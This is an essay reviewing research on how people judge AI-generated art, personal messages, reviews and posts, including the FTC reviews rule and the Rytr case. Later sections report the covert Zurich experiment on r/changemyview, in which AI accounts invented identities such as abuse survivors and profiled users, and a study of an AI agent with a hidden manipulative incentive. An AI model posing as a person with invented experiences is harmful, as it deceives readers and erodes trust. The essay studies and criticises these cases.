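The survey found curiosity as well as dislike. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that 61% of streaming users would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once, but 43% would skip such songs. Support has fallen fastest in the United States, where the share who call AI a valuable tool for musicians dropped by 17 points in a year to 37%. In Brazil the share is 61%. Luminate, an entertainment analytics company, also found a decline. Its measure of interest in AI music, which is negative when more people are uncomfortable than comfortable, fell from -13% in May 2025 to -20% that November. Michigan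 Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* adds that about a third of those surveyed were indifferent.

Low listening figures for AI music are weak evidence that people reject it. Fully AI-generated tracks reportedly make up about a third of monthly uploads to Apple Music but less than 0.5% of listening (Barmack, 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*). Most people have never heard these songs, so they have not rejected them. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations, and new songs by unknown human musicians struggle to find listeners too. Some AI acts do become popular when they reach an audience. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that a band called the Velvet Sundown had a million monthly listeners on Spotify before it revealed that its music was synthetic.

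### Why a human maker might matter

Some people may rate AI work lower because they are angry about artists' pay or about companies training models on art without consent. But *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* argues that these issues do not explain the full range of reactions. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

People use the time and work that went into a painting as a clue to its quality, which is hard to judge directly. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* calls the rule usually sensible, since a book that someone revised for years tends to be better than a first draft, although inspiration can produce good work quickly. Todasco and Cesare tested the idea by asking readers how long a story they had read took to write. For the same text, the typical estimate was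 148 minutes under the human name and 6 minutes under Claude's. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, including among those who knew that the author was an AI.

If effort were the whole explanation, a gap that wide should have clearly lowered the AI story's ratings, but it did not. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with people who enjoy a story concluding that it must have taken a long time, just as people who love a picture conclude that a person made it. A better test would tell readers at random that the same human author spent either an hour or a month on a story, and do the same for an AI-assisted one.

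Another explanation is that people treat art as communication. A reader of a poem about grief wants to know what loss was like for someone, and a language model has never lost anyone. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes a study in which people who thought a work was AI-generated felt less awe, which in turn reduced their empathy. The meta-analysis of visual art also fits this explanation, because the label affected perceived meaning more than liking or color. In several of the writing experiments, the penalty largely disappeared once Raj and colleagues accounted for how well readers thought the author understood human feelings and experiences.

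The researchers favor the explanation that readers rate AI-labeled text lower because it seems less authentic. In every experiment that measured this, readers found the AI-labeled text less authentic, and the label no longer lowered ratings once the analysis adjusted for perceived authenticity. But a reader who calls a story inauthentic may only be repeating that a machine wrote it. And since each reader judged authenticity and rated the text at the same time, the analysis can't show that one judgment caused the other.

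Rarity is the explanation with the least evidence. Scarce things usually fetch higher prices, and human paintings are scarcer than AI pictures, which anyone can generate by the thousand. *Struggle Premium* (2026) cites market studies in which buyers paid more for human-made art even after accounting for its technical and aesthetic qualities, but that could equally reflect rarity or effort. Rarity is also a poor explanation for the penalty on stories and songs, because a human novel can be copied as many times as people want. None of the label experiments above varied how rare the work was.

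People may also be defending the idea that creativity sets humans apart. *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (PsyPost, 2023) reports four experiments on this. In one, participants saw two AI-generated paintings, one labeled as human work and the other as AI work. They felt less awe at the one labeled as AI work, but the whole difference came from participants who believed strongly that only humans can be creative. By contrast, Raj and colleagues asked readers how far AI threatened their identity, and in two experiments with about 900 people each, feelings of threat did not explain the penalty for AI-labeled work. The two results are compatible because someone can believe that art needs a human mind without feeling threatened by a chatbot's short story.

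### The argument from origin

These studies show what people value and something of why, but not whether they are right to value it. The case that they are can be set out in three steps:

1. The way someone made a work is part of what makes it valuable.
2. Generating a work with AI leaves out the human act that matters.
3. So an AI-generated work is worth less than an identical work by a person.

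The claim that a work's origin is part of its value is easy to accept in some cases. A father would not swap his daughter's drawing of a horse for a better one by a stranger. Dutton's view that every artwork is a kind of performance extends the claim to strangers' work, because we admire what the pianist or painter managed to do. People who think only the look or sound of a work counts will reject the claim, but it is modest, since it allows beauty to be another part of the work's value.

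Most of the difficulty is in the second step, because "the human act that matters" could mean several things. Photography shows that it can't just mean making the marks by hand. A camera records the whole image in a fraction of a second, and in the nineteenth century this made people anxious about art. De Rooij compares that anxiety to the present reaction to AI. Photography is now an established art because audiences learned to see that photographers choose where to stand, when to press the shutter and which few pictures to keep.

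A good photograph differs from a careless snapshot in how much the photographer decided, and the same test would separate some AI-generated pictures from others. A defender of the argument can reply that a photographer had to be in front of something real, and that a one-line prompt leaves the light, the composition and the faces to the model. That is true of a one-line prompt, but a careless snapshot also leaves a great deal to the camera, and few people admire it as art.

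Suppose an illustrator spends three weeks on one AI-generated image. She rewrites the prompt many times, rejects four hundred versions, repaints the hands and changes the light until the picture matches what she imagined. The human act is largely present in this picture, so the second step of the argument, that the human act is missing, fails here. It may still hold for an image her neighbor generated in a few minutes.

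Audiences do not always give credit for such work. In the experiment with the prizewinning stories, those credited to "a person using AI" did as badly as those credited to AI alone. Other evidence suggests people do distinguish between kinds of AI use. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that ratings of essays and stories dropped especially when AI had contributed new content. In Deezer's latest survey, 54% would find it unacceptable for their favorite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering. The readers of the prizewinning stories knew only that the author had used an AI model, and many may have assumed it did most of the writing. An illustrator who wants credit for her three weeks would do better to show the rejected versions than to label the work "AI-assisted".

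A listener who enjoys a song until he learns it is AI-generated is in much the same position as Smith, Dutton's admirer of the sped-up piano recording. He has lost a good reason for loving the song if he loved it partly because he thought a woman was singing about her own divorce, but not if he just liked the bass line.

One person can react in both ways. In *Who Is Kasia?*, Machajewski (2026) describes being charmed by a Polish version of "Sultans of Swing" on YouTube, then growing unsure that its singer existed. Machajewski first thought of the word "slop", then noticed that the song was still impressive and that the wish to hear it remained. So the conclusion holds only for people who wanted something from the maker, and only for the part of a work's value that depended on the maker.

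### Is it prejudice?

Critics of the objection call it a bias, because a reader who praises a paragraph under one name and faults it under another is not judging the paragraph. In *The human-authorship halo*, evaluators, both people and AI models, judged the same features of a text in opposite ways depending on its label. People who say they loathe AI art pick it as their favorite when it is unlabeled. If the words "made by AI" can make a picture look less colorful, the label is affecting what people think they see.

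The usual reply is that considering a work's origin is not prejudice, because origin is relevant. Prejudice means judging something by an irrelevant feature or refusing to look at the evidence. Someone who thinks less of a marathon time after learning that the runner took a taxi is doing neither. The readers who guessed that Claude's story took 6 minutes to write and a human's took 148 were also right that the AI had taken far less time. The dislike also doesn't seem to come only from ignorance. In Scientific American, a researcher describes three experiments with 100 participants each, in which people who knew more about AI art judged it less ethical.

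The reply works well for admiration and for the sense that someone is speaking to us, but not for judgments of color, or for a reader who calls a sentence clumsy only after seeing the AI label. Those judgments are supposed to be about what is on the canvas or the page. The meta-analysis found a larger effect on perceived meaning and skill, where origin is relevant, than on basic perception and enjoyment. On that evidence, much of the penalty for AI art is defensible, though some of it is bias.

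Even a reasonable preference for human work can hurt people when the label is wrong. The prizewinning writers had done everything expected of an artist under the argument from origin, but readers who believed AI had written their stories still rated them lower.

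## Messages, posts and reviews: sincerity and first-hand experience

When people present a message, post or review as their own, they imply that they mean it and that they had any experience it describes. Readers don't expect the same of songs and stories, so they don't assume that a crime novelist has lived through the events of the novel. If AI wrote the message, post or review, either implied claim can be false even when every sentence is true.

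Suppose a manager gives a chatbot a few details and asks it to write a condolence note to an employee whose father has died. The chatbot writes that her father taught for thirty years and that colleagues have covered her shifts. Both facts are correct, and the manager sends the note without reading it. The employee wrongly takes it as a sign that he stopped to think about her loss.

A claim to experience can fail in the same way. A chatbot could compile a hotel review from the hotel's website and a few older reviews, noting that breakfast ends at ten and that rooms facing the street are noisy. Both points may be right, but if the review appears under a traveler's name, readers will count that traveler as another guest who heard the noise. Fifty such reviews would seem to come from fifty guests who heard it, when perhaps only two did.

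The employee is mistaken about how much her manager cares. Most people reading the hotel's reviews don't mind what the reviewer feels about them, but they are mistaken about how much evidence they have. Research on sincerity therefore comes mainly from studies of personal and emotional messages, and research on first-hand experience mainly from studies of reviews and advice forums.

### Emotional messages from companies

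Companies often send customers emotional messages, such as thanks or sympathy. In *The AI-Authorship Effect*, Kirk and Givi (2025) report seven preregistered experiments on how people react to such messages. When people believed that AI rather than a human had written the message, they were less loyal to the company and less willing to recommend it. The researchers' explanation is that the message seems less authentic, which provokes moral disgust, a feeling that someone has done something wrong.

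Kirk and Givi also found that the penalty was smaller when the message was factual, when AI had only edited it, and when the AI signed it. Newswise's *Do Customers Perceive AI-Written Communications as Less Authentic* describes a memo signed by "The Summit Apparel AI Chatbot", which people viewed more favorably than an AI-generated message signed by a company representative. People seem to object to a human name under feelings that the human did not put into words, since an AI signature should not have helped if they simply disliked machine-written text.

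Another experiment supports this reading. When participants believed that the sender was reusing a message, the effect reversed, and they judged the human more harshly than the AI.

The penalty also shrank when people believed that AI writes most marketing messages. Expectations might matter here as they do with printed greeting cards. Everybody knows a stranger wrote the verse, so the recipient looks instead at who remembered the birthday and what they added by hand. AI-written messages from shops could come to seem just as ordinary. This is harder to imagine for a letter from a close friend, and the marketing experiments can't settle that question because few customers expect personal affection from a clothing company.

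Senders can feel uneasy too. NYIT's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) summarizes research by Kirk and colleagues finding that people who have AI write something heartfelt, such as a Valentine's Day note, often feel guilty about taking credit for words they did not write. Using AI for ideas is less of a problem than having it write the whole message.

### Personal letters compared with other writing

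Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared personal messages with other kinds of writing. They prepared eighteen Japanese texts, three for each of six purposes: to convince, interact, reflect, describe, explore and imagine. The texts meant to interact were an email to a friend after a long time out of touch, a thank-you letter and a letter encouraging a friend in the hospital. Those meant to describe were an encyclopedia entry about an animal, a news report on a natural disaster and a guide to operating new equipment.

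Each of the 261 participants read four texts and rated the supposed author on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and on how much they would like further contact. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, and highlighted those sentences. Participants rated the author again and explained any change. In fact, the researchers had made up the percentages. The AI model GPT-4o had written all eighteen texts, and a Japanese speaker had made minor corrections.

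The analysis covers 990 of these before-and-after comparisons. The more AI involvement participants were told about, the more their opinion of the author fell on all five measures. It fell most for writers of personal messages. On seven-point scales, their ratings dropped by about a third of a point more per question on trustworthiness than those of people who wrote descriptive texts, and by about half a point more on caring and likability.

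Competence was an exception. The paper reports that AI use boosted the perceived competence of people writing personal messages, but its figures compare them with people writing descriptive texts, whose competence ratings fell sharply. It is safer to conclude that the message writers' ratings fell less.

Participants' explanations help show why the type of text mattered. GPT-5 sorted 929 of them into nine themes, and two of the researchers checked the results. The table counts the explanations that gave a reason for a lower opinion.

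| Reason for a lower opinion | Personal messages | Descriptive texts | All six purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks human warmth or sincerity | 22 | 7 | 71 |
| AI is out of place in this kind of writing | 29 | 4 | 82 |
| The author made too little effort | 10 | 11 | 103 |
| The author seems less credible or expert | 7 | 39 | 144 |
| The style is stiff or unnatural | 21 | 22 | 132 |

With the letters, readers mostly complained that the author didn't mean the words or that AI shouldn't have been used at all. With the encyclopedia entry and the equipment guide, they worried about whether the author knew the subject or had checked what the AI supplied.

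The researchers classed an apology letter under "convince", but participants made the same complaint about it as about the letters to friends. One participant, told that AI accounted for only 10% of the letter, wrote that using AI "even just a little" made them doubt the apology. The researchers also classed a campaign speech under "convince". Of the seven scenarios Pew put to Americans, AI help with a candidate's speech drew the most negative reactions.

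Many participants had no complaint. In 183 explanations, they described the AI's role as appropriate or merely supportive, usually when told that it had contributed less than half the text. In another 87, they credited AI with making the text better or easier to read. People who rated their own AI skills highly were more forgiving, although this mattered less than the kind of text.

Some participants were falsely told that no AI had been involved, and several then thought more highly of the author. One praised the writer of a policy report, which GPT-4o had written, as intelligent, capable and sincere. Readers judge sincerity partly by how they believe the author worked, because the text alone doesn't show it.

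The letters in this study were addressed to imaginary friends. A real recipient might mind more than a paid participant does, or might forgive a friend who has always struggled with writing. All the participants were in Japan, and the etiquette of thanks and apology varies between countries. Asking the same questions twice, with an announcement about AI in between, also encourages people to change their answers. The group told "0%" also answered twice, which provides some check on this.

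Earlier research on whether AI seems caring has mixed results, according to Nakano and colleagues. In some studies, people found AI less warm and empathetic than humans, especially in health communication. In others, they rated AI-written text as highly as human text or higher, and one paper reported that outside evaluators saw AI as more compassionate than expert humans. These results can be consistent if readers respond both to the wording and to the person they imagine behind it. For example, a woman whose pet is dying may be comforted by a message from her sister until she learns that a chatbot wrote it.

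### Reviews and the claim to have been there

A review is useful because its author used the product or visited the place. A manufacturer can list a kettle's capacity, but only an owner knows whether the lid still closes after six months. A language model has never owned a kettle, though it can report what owners have said. It can also write "I've had mine since March" when no such owner exists.

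In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made this claim to experience the basis of a rule. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on October 21, 2024. Its section on fake reviews forbids a business to write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents any of three things:

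- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used or otherwise had experience with the product, service or business
- what that experience was

A business also breaks the rule if it buys such a review about itself when it knew or should have known the review was false, or if it obtains one from its staff or their close relatives. When the FTC issued the rule, the maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation, though courts can set much lower amounts. The prohibition does not mention AI, so a company that pays one customer to write fifty reviews under different names breaks it even if the customer types every word.

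The FTC's explanation of the rule discusses what counts as "experience" of a product. A trade association asked about someone who tastes a restaurant's food without visiting the restaurant. The FTC replied that this person has legitimate experience of the product but should not overstate it. So someone who has only eaten a restaurant's takeaway can review the food, but should not praise the atmosphere as if they had dined there.

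The rule places almost no limits on insincerity. FTC staff said it doesn't apply to reviewers who say they like a product when they don't, because it covers what happened to the reviewer and not the reviewer's opinion. It also doesn't ban AI-generated presenters in advertising. The FTC deliberately worded it to allow "virtual influencers", computer-generated characters that promote products, as long as the testimonials are not fake or false. Ordinary consumers can't be liable under it for what they write, so the guest from the earlier example, who has a chatbot turn notes about a hotel stay into a review, would not be liable even if the chatbot misled readers about the pool by adding a swim that never took place.

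The FTC's case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, centered on this last possibility. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that the tool often produced reviews containing specific, important details unrelated to what the user had typed. Rytr settled by agreeing not to offer any service for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC canceled the settlement, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported.

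The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that Rytr's tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. It also points out that the complaint did not identify any false review that someone had created and used. It compares punishing Rytr to punishing the makers of pencils, typewriters or any other tool that someone might use to write a false advertisement.

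The point about missing evidence is strong. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil does not supply the details. If an AI tool adds a swim that never happened, an honest customer may vouch for it without noticing, whereas someone writing with a pencil would have to invent it deliberately. The "editable first draft" defense depends on people editing the draft, and experiments suggest that most don't.

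On the day it canceled the Rytr settlement, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations of the reviews rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* describes the letters as the FTC's first public enforcement action under the rule, fourteen months after it took effect.

The case also shows why it is hard to say how many reviews are AI-written, or how many of those are fake. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that any had been published. Nakano and colleagues note that people, even those who know a lot about language models, increasingly can't tell AI-generated text from human writing unless someone tells them. Even software that identified AI writing perfectly would miscount fake reviews, because some AI-written reviews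 are honest and people write fake ones too.

When the FTC asked for public comments on its proposed rule, many individuals wrote that authentic reviews matter and that the agency should ban fake ones. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample of shoppers. They were also asking for protection from fake reviews in general, which someone can want without objecting to a real customer who uses a chatbot to write a review.

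### Advice from people who have tried it

Websites where people answer each other's questions also depend on experience. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 users of sites such as Stack Overflow (for programmers), Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and interviewed eleven of them. New questions on Stack Overflow fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024. The researchers think AI sped up a decline that also had other causes.

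Most interviewees now ask AI first for quick facts, but go back to the communities for questions that require judgment or knowledge of how something turned out. One frequent Reddit commenter uses AI for "a rough map" and asks people "when I want to know if it actually works". Another interviewee distrusts confident AI answers without examples, and values the reputations, votes and arguments attached to a human post.

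On a programming forum, someone who writes "this fixed it on my machine" offers evidence that a model's prediction doesn't. The votes and replies are also useful because other people have tried the fix, and one of them may report that it deleted their files. A member who posts an untested AI answer under their own name benefits from the trust this testing creates without contributing a test. Most of the objection disappears if the member ran the code before posting, even if AI wrote the explanation.

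People who mostly answered questions and posted comments were more critical than those who mainly read. They worried about the standing they had built up over years and feared that AI answers would make real expertise harder to recognize. A Canadian contributor who refuses to use AI also resented the platform for selling his unpaid work to AI companies, a complaint about exploitation that has little to do with authenticity. Some of the people who mainly read liked AI summaries, and two argued that if they couldn't tell the difference anyway, they might as well ask AI directly.

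One moderator admitted that he and his friends could not promise that the posts they approved came from humans. Another, who withdrew from the study before being interviewed, called Reddit "my pure and unpolluted land" and said AI was contaminating it.

In the survey, more than half of respondents preferred to avoid AI-generated material in posts, and about half said they ignored posts they suspected of being AI-generated. Respondents also reported asking, answering and commenting less than they had before generative AI, though this comparison relies on their memory.

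The study is better evidence that some members value lived experience than of how many do. The researchers recruited largely through the communities and at their own university, so people who had already left for AI were probably underrepresented. The paper also has inconsistencies. It attributes almost the same words to two interviewees, and it counts a man who says he will never use AI among the readers who like AI summaries. The contrast between contributors and readers therefore rests on very few people, some of whom are hard to classify.

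### People who need help with the words

A Polish engineer working in Leeds wants to console a colleague whose husband has died. She knows what she would say in Polish, but she is afraid of sounding cold in English. If she tells a chatbot what she wants to say and it finds the English phrases, the sympathy in the letter is hers. Nakano and colleagues observe that people writing in a second language often use AI to get the language right, not to avoid thinking. They suggest that readers might be more understanding if writers openly explained this, though they did not test it. Kirk and Givi found a smaller penalty for messages AI had only edited, which gives some reason to expect that readers would be.

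Some disabled people have an equally good case for using AI. A man with dyslexia may have to choose between a letter written with AI and a two-line text message. For a woman whose hands hurt when she types, dictating three sentences for a chatbot to expand may take more effort than writing a page takes someone else. Readers who treat AI use as a sign of laziness will misjudge both. A general rule against AI-written messages would burden such people most, and would do nothing about the manager who could have written his own note but didn't bother.

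The defense also applies to anyone who revises a draft until it matches what they mean. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people do this in practice.

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A 2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own paragraph based on the rating, the list or the writer's paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in minor ways.

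In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own, and they weren't just saving effort, because they had already written one. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. This is good evidence for the defense. Many people know what they think but struggle to put it well, and for them an AI draft may be closer to what they mean than anything they would have written alone.

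But the drafts also changed how the writers came across. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their views when AI had helped than when the writers had worked alone. With AI, the writers also seemed friendlier, less angry, richer and better educated. The odds that a reader would take the writer for a native English speaker were about four times as high. If readers judged 50% of a group to be native speakers from their unaided writing, they would judge about 80% to be native speakers with AI.

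Some of this happened even when the AI was only asked to improve or rewrite the writer's own paragraph, though the changes were about half as large as when it started from a bare rating. The impressions writers gave also became more alike. Writers who seemed unsure in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed sure gained 2.6.

The engineer in Leeds might welcome much of this, because a reader who would have been distracted by a missing "a" or "the" can pay attention to her argument. But if AI made her sound surer than she is, it would change the opinion she expresses. When asked, the British writers liked the idea of AI making them clearer, and most did not want it to make them seem more extreme, yet they approved drafts that did both.

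Röttger and colleagues then tried to prevent this. They warned a new group of 669 writers that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, but this had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited or which version they preferred. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either. Generating several drafts and having a separate program pick the one predicted to stay closest to the writer's stance cut the added extremity by more than half. However, writers liked these drafts less, choosing them over their own paragraphs 49% of the time instead of 59%. The more faithful drafts also made the writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable.

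So a writer's approval is a weaker guarantee of sincerity than it appears. It rules out cases like the manager's unread note, but people also approve text that portrays them in ways they say they don't want. The stakes in the study were low, and someone writing to a bereaved friend may read a draft more carefully than someone paid to discuss vaccination policy. Political opinions are also a special case, since a condolence letter doesn't require the writer to sound confident.

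Two further experiments show how writers can benefit from using AI. In one, 802 readers each had 20 pence and could send some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers would triple the amount, and the writer could then decide how much to give back, so sending more was a sign of trust. Readers sent AI-assisted writers about 1.6 pence more than unassisted ones, and the gap was widest where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most. In the other experiment, AI-written paragraphs changed readers' minds more than human ones did, but only when the AI had changed the impression of the writer a lot.

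Unlike these readers, Nakano's participants were told about the AI, and they trusted the writers less. A writer who doesn't disclose using AI can therefore gain trust that an open one would lose, so even people with honest reasons for using it have a motive not to disclose it.

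## Deception and manipulation: bots, fake personas and fabricated video

A hotel guest who asks a chatbot to write up their notes may mislead readers without meaning to. Other people use AI to mislead deliberately, or to change what others think without them noticing. People usually call this "manipulation", but they use the word for three different activities.

Persuasion means changing someone's mind with reasons or evidence that they can weigh for themselves. Deception, as before, means intentionally causing someone to believe something false. Manipulation means influencing someone covertly, or by exploiting a weakness, in a way that bypasses their judgment.

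Suppose a bot, an account run by software, poses as a nurse on a forum and argues for shorter night shifts, citing accurate figures on accidents. Readers can check the figures, so the argument is persuasion, but the bot's operator is deceiving them about who is speaking. Now suppose an insurance company knows that a woman is anxious about her heart and shows her an openly labeled AI advert picturing a family dinner with an empty chair. The advert contains no lie and names its sponsor, but it works on her fear more than her judgment, so it is arguably manipulation without deception.

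A man who sends his friends a fabricated video of the mayor riding a hippo to work isn't deceiving or manipulating them, as long as they get the joke. If a stranger reposts a more plausible clip to make people believe it, that is deception. Someone who believes the clip and passes it on spreads a falsehood but isn't deceiving anyone.

Persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) define "epistemic manipulation" as the structured triggering of predictable mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. By that standard, a charity that shows one hungry child instead of a table of statistics is manipulating its donors. The definition also leaves out secrecy, which many people mind most.

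### Why covert influence bothers people

People can object to covert influence even when everything they heard was true. We listen to a car salesman differently from a friend who owns the same car. When we know that someone wants to change our mind, we can ask what they stand to gain, look for what they left out, or end the conversation. A chatbot that mentions only the benefits of a policy whenever money comes up could mislead a user using only accurate statements, and the user would have no reason to look for the costs.

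In most arguments about politics or health, we take some facts on trust and judge partly by who vouches for them. An argument can be judged without regard to who makes it when the reader can check every step, as in a geometry proof.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives some idea of how people react when they learn that an AI is manipulating them. Participants interacted with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive, and some were shown its manipulative tactics. Those participants rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 among the others, a large gap for an experiment of this kind. After the researchers revealed the incentive to everyone, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had at the start, so one manipulative agent can reduce trust in honest ones.

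### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to these posts without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit.

According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software selected new posts and randomly assigned each to one of three types of reply. Generic replies used only the text of the post. For personalized replies, a separate AI model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software drafted sixteen replies, another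 model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

The invented identities that the forum's moderators list in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) are a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. One account claimed to be "a male survivor" of statutory rape who was 15 when a 22-year-old woman targeted him. Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" the harm done by talk of men versus women, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In their profiling instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers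 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also falsely told the model that users had given informed consent.

The accounts often invented identities. Jaidka and Ahmed had an AI model classify 1,532 of their comments, and 43% claimed a personal identity. Some of these claims were milder than surviving rape, such as having a certain job or nationality. About 65% of the comments appealed to first-hand experience, which no AI account could have had, and 75% cited outside sources. Earlier studies found that most human counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority, though those comments came from other threads.

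Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for the mental shortcuts in their definition of manipulation. They found that 44% of the bots' comments used a vivid or memorable case instead of evidence of how common something is. They give no comparable figure for human members, so it is unclear whether the bots were more manipulative in this sense than people were.

According to the draft, 18% of personalized replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of generic replies, 9% of community-aligned replies and 3% of human replies. The personalized replies did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced human persuaders.

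These figures probably make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The random assignment was only among the three AI methods, so it does not provide a fair comparison with people. The human figure averages all direct replies, including hasty ones, whereas each AI reply was selected from sixteen candidates. The researchers also left out more than half of the 1,061 posts because they had disappeared from the forum, which could have distorted the rates. A delta shows that someone found a reply convincing that day, but the change of opinion may not have lasted.

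The study also can't show how much the lies helped. The researchers did not randomly vary whether an account claimed to be a survivor or a counselor, so users might have awarded a delta for a good argument or for a moving but invented story. The profiling, which alarmed many people, made almost no difference, since 18% and 17% are too close to tell apart. In an earlier controlled trial that Jaidka and Ahmed describe, personal information did make an AI debater more persuasive.

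### What people objected to

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Carissa Véliz, an ethics professor at Oxford, who said the experiment relied on "manipulation and deceit with non-consenting research subjects". The moderators also objected that the bots had intruded on a place meant for people. It is unclear how many members shared each of these objections. Members and other readers left roughly 1,500 comments under the announcement, but Jaidka and Ahmed classified the bots' comments instead.

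Besides hiding the use of AI, the bots claimed experiences they had never had. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator said they had made "manifestly untrue" statements such as "I am a sexual assault survivor". Members who read these statements took fiction for evidence about what abuse is like. One of the website's readers asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflects real single Black parents or a mixture of stereotypes. Another thought none of this mattered, because words have the same effect whoever wrote them and everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym. But a pseudonym only hides a name, and people don't expect someone who uses one to invent a sexual assault.

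Members had agreed to persuasion by asking for arguments against their views, as the researchers pointed out in their defense. But the members had not agreed to let someone search their old posts for clues to what might persuade them. The CMV Mod Team objected that AI had targeted people "in personal ways that they did not sign up for". It is reasonable to resent this even though the profiling barely improved the results, because the intrusion happened either way.

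The complaint about the lack of consent is mainly about research ethics. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says that participants must know about a study's risks even if they are low. The complaint would have been much the same if students had typed the comments, so it is not an objection to AI-generated content as such.

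The researchers replied that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. This explains why they didn't label each comment, but not why they didn't ask the moderators, who say they would have refused. The researchers could also have tested covert persuasion on people who knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Such a warning may make participants more guarded, but that experiment still produced usable results.

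The CMV Mod Team called the forum "a decidedly human space" and wrote that people do not come there to discuss their views with AI. The forum's rule is against undisclosed AI, but this objection would also apply to bots that were disclosed. Bots can also damage the trust of members who never encounter one. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. One commenter at Retraction Watch predicted that if such bots became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable". Others thought that Reddit was already full of bots and that the trust had been misplaced.

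In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave Reddit users symbolic awards from human and bot accounts. The awards mostly had little effect, but those that a bot gave at random made recipients less active, at least for a while. By contrast, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports that a bot brought more arguments into group discussions even when participants knew it was AI. In one of its two studies, people in groups with the bot felt they had fewer opportunities to take part, whether or not the bot's label mentioned AI. A bot may therefore leave people feeling they have less room to participate even if they don't object to it being AI.

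The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but it initially defended publication, saying the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that such advice was not binding. It also said the researchers had decided not to publish.

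The university's first answer dealt with harm to individual members, such as trauma. Even if that risk was minimal, the answer did not address the moderators' complaint that the experiment had harmed the community as a whole.

### Videos that everyone knows are AI-generated

If deception were the whole problem, people should stop objecting when everyone knows that the content is AI-generated. Sora, OpenAI's platform for making and sharing AI-generated videos, provides a rough test. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analyzed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*.

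Many commenters enjoyed what they saw ("Simple yet genius") or asked how to make something similar. Some called a video fake, meaning that it had mistakes ("Ducks don't have hands"). The researchers quote hardly anyone who minded that a machine had made the videos.

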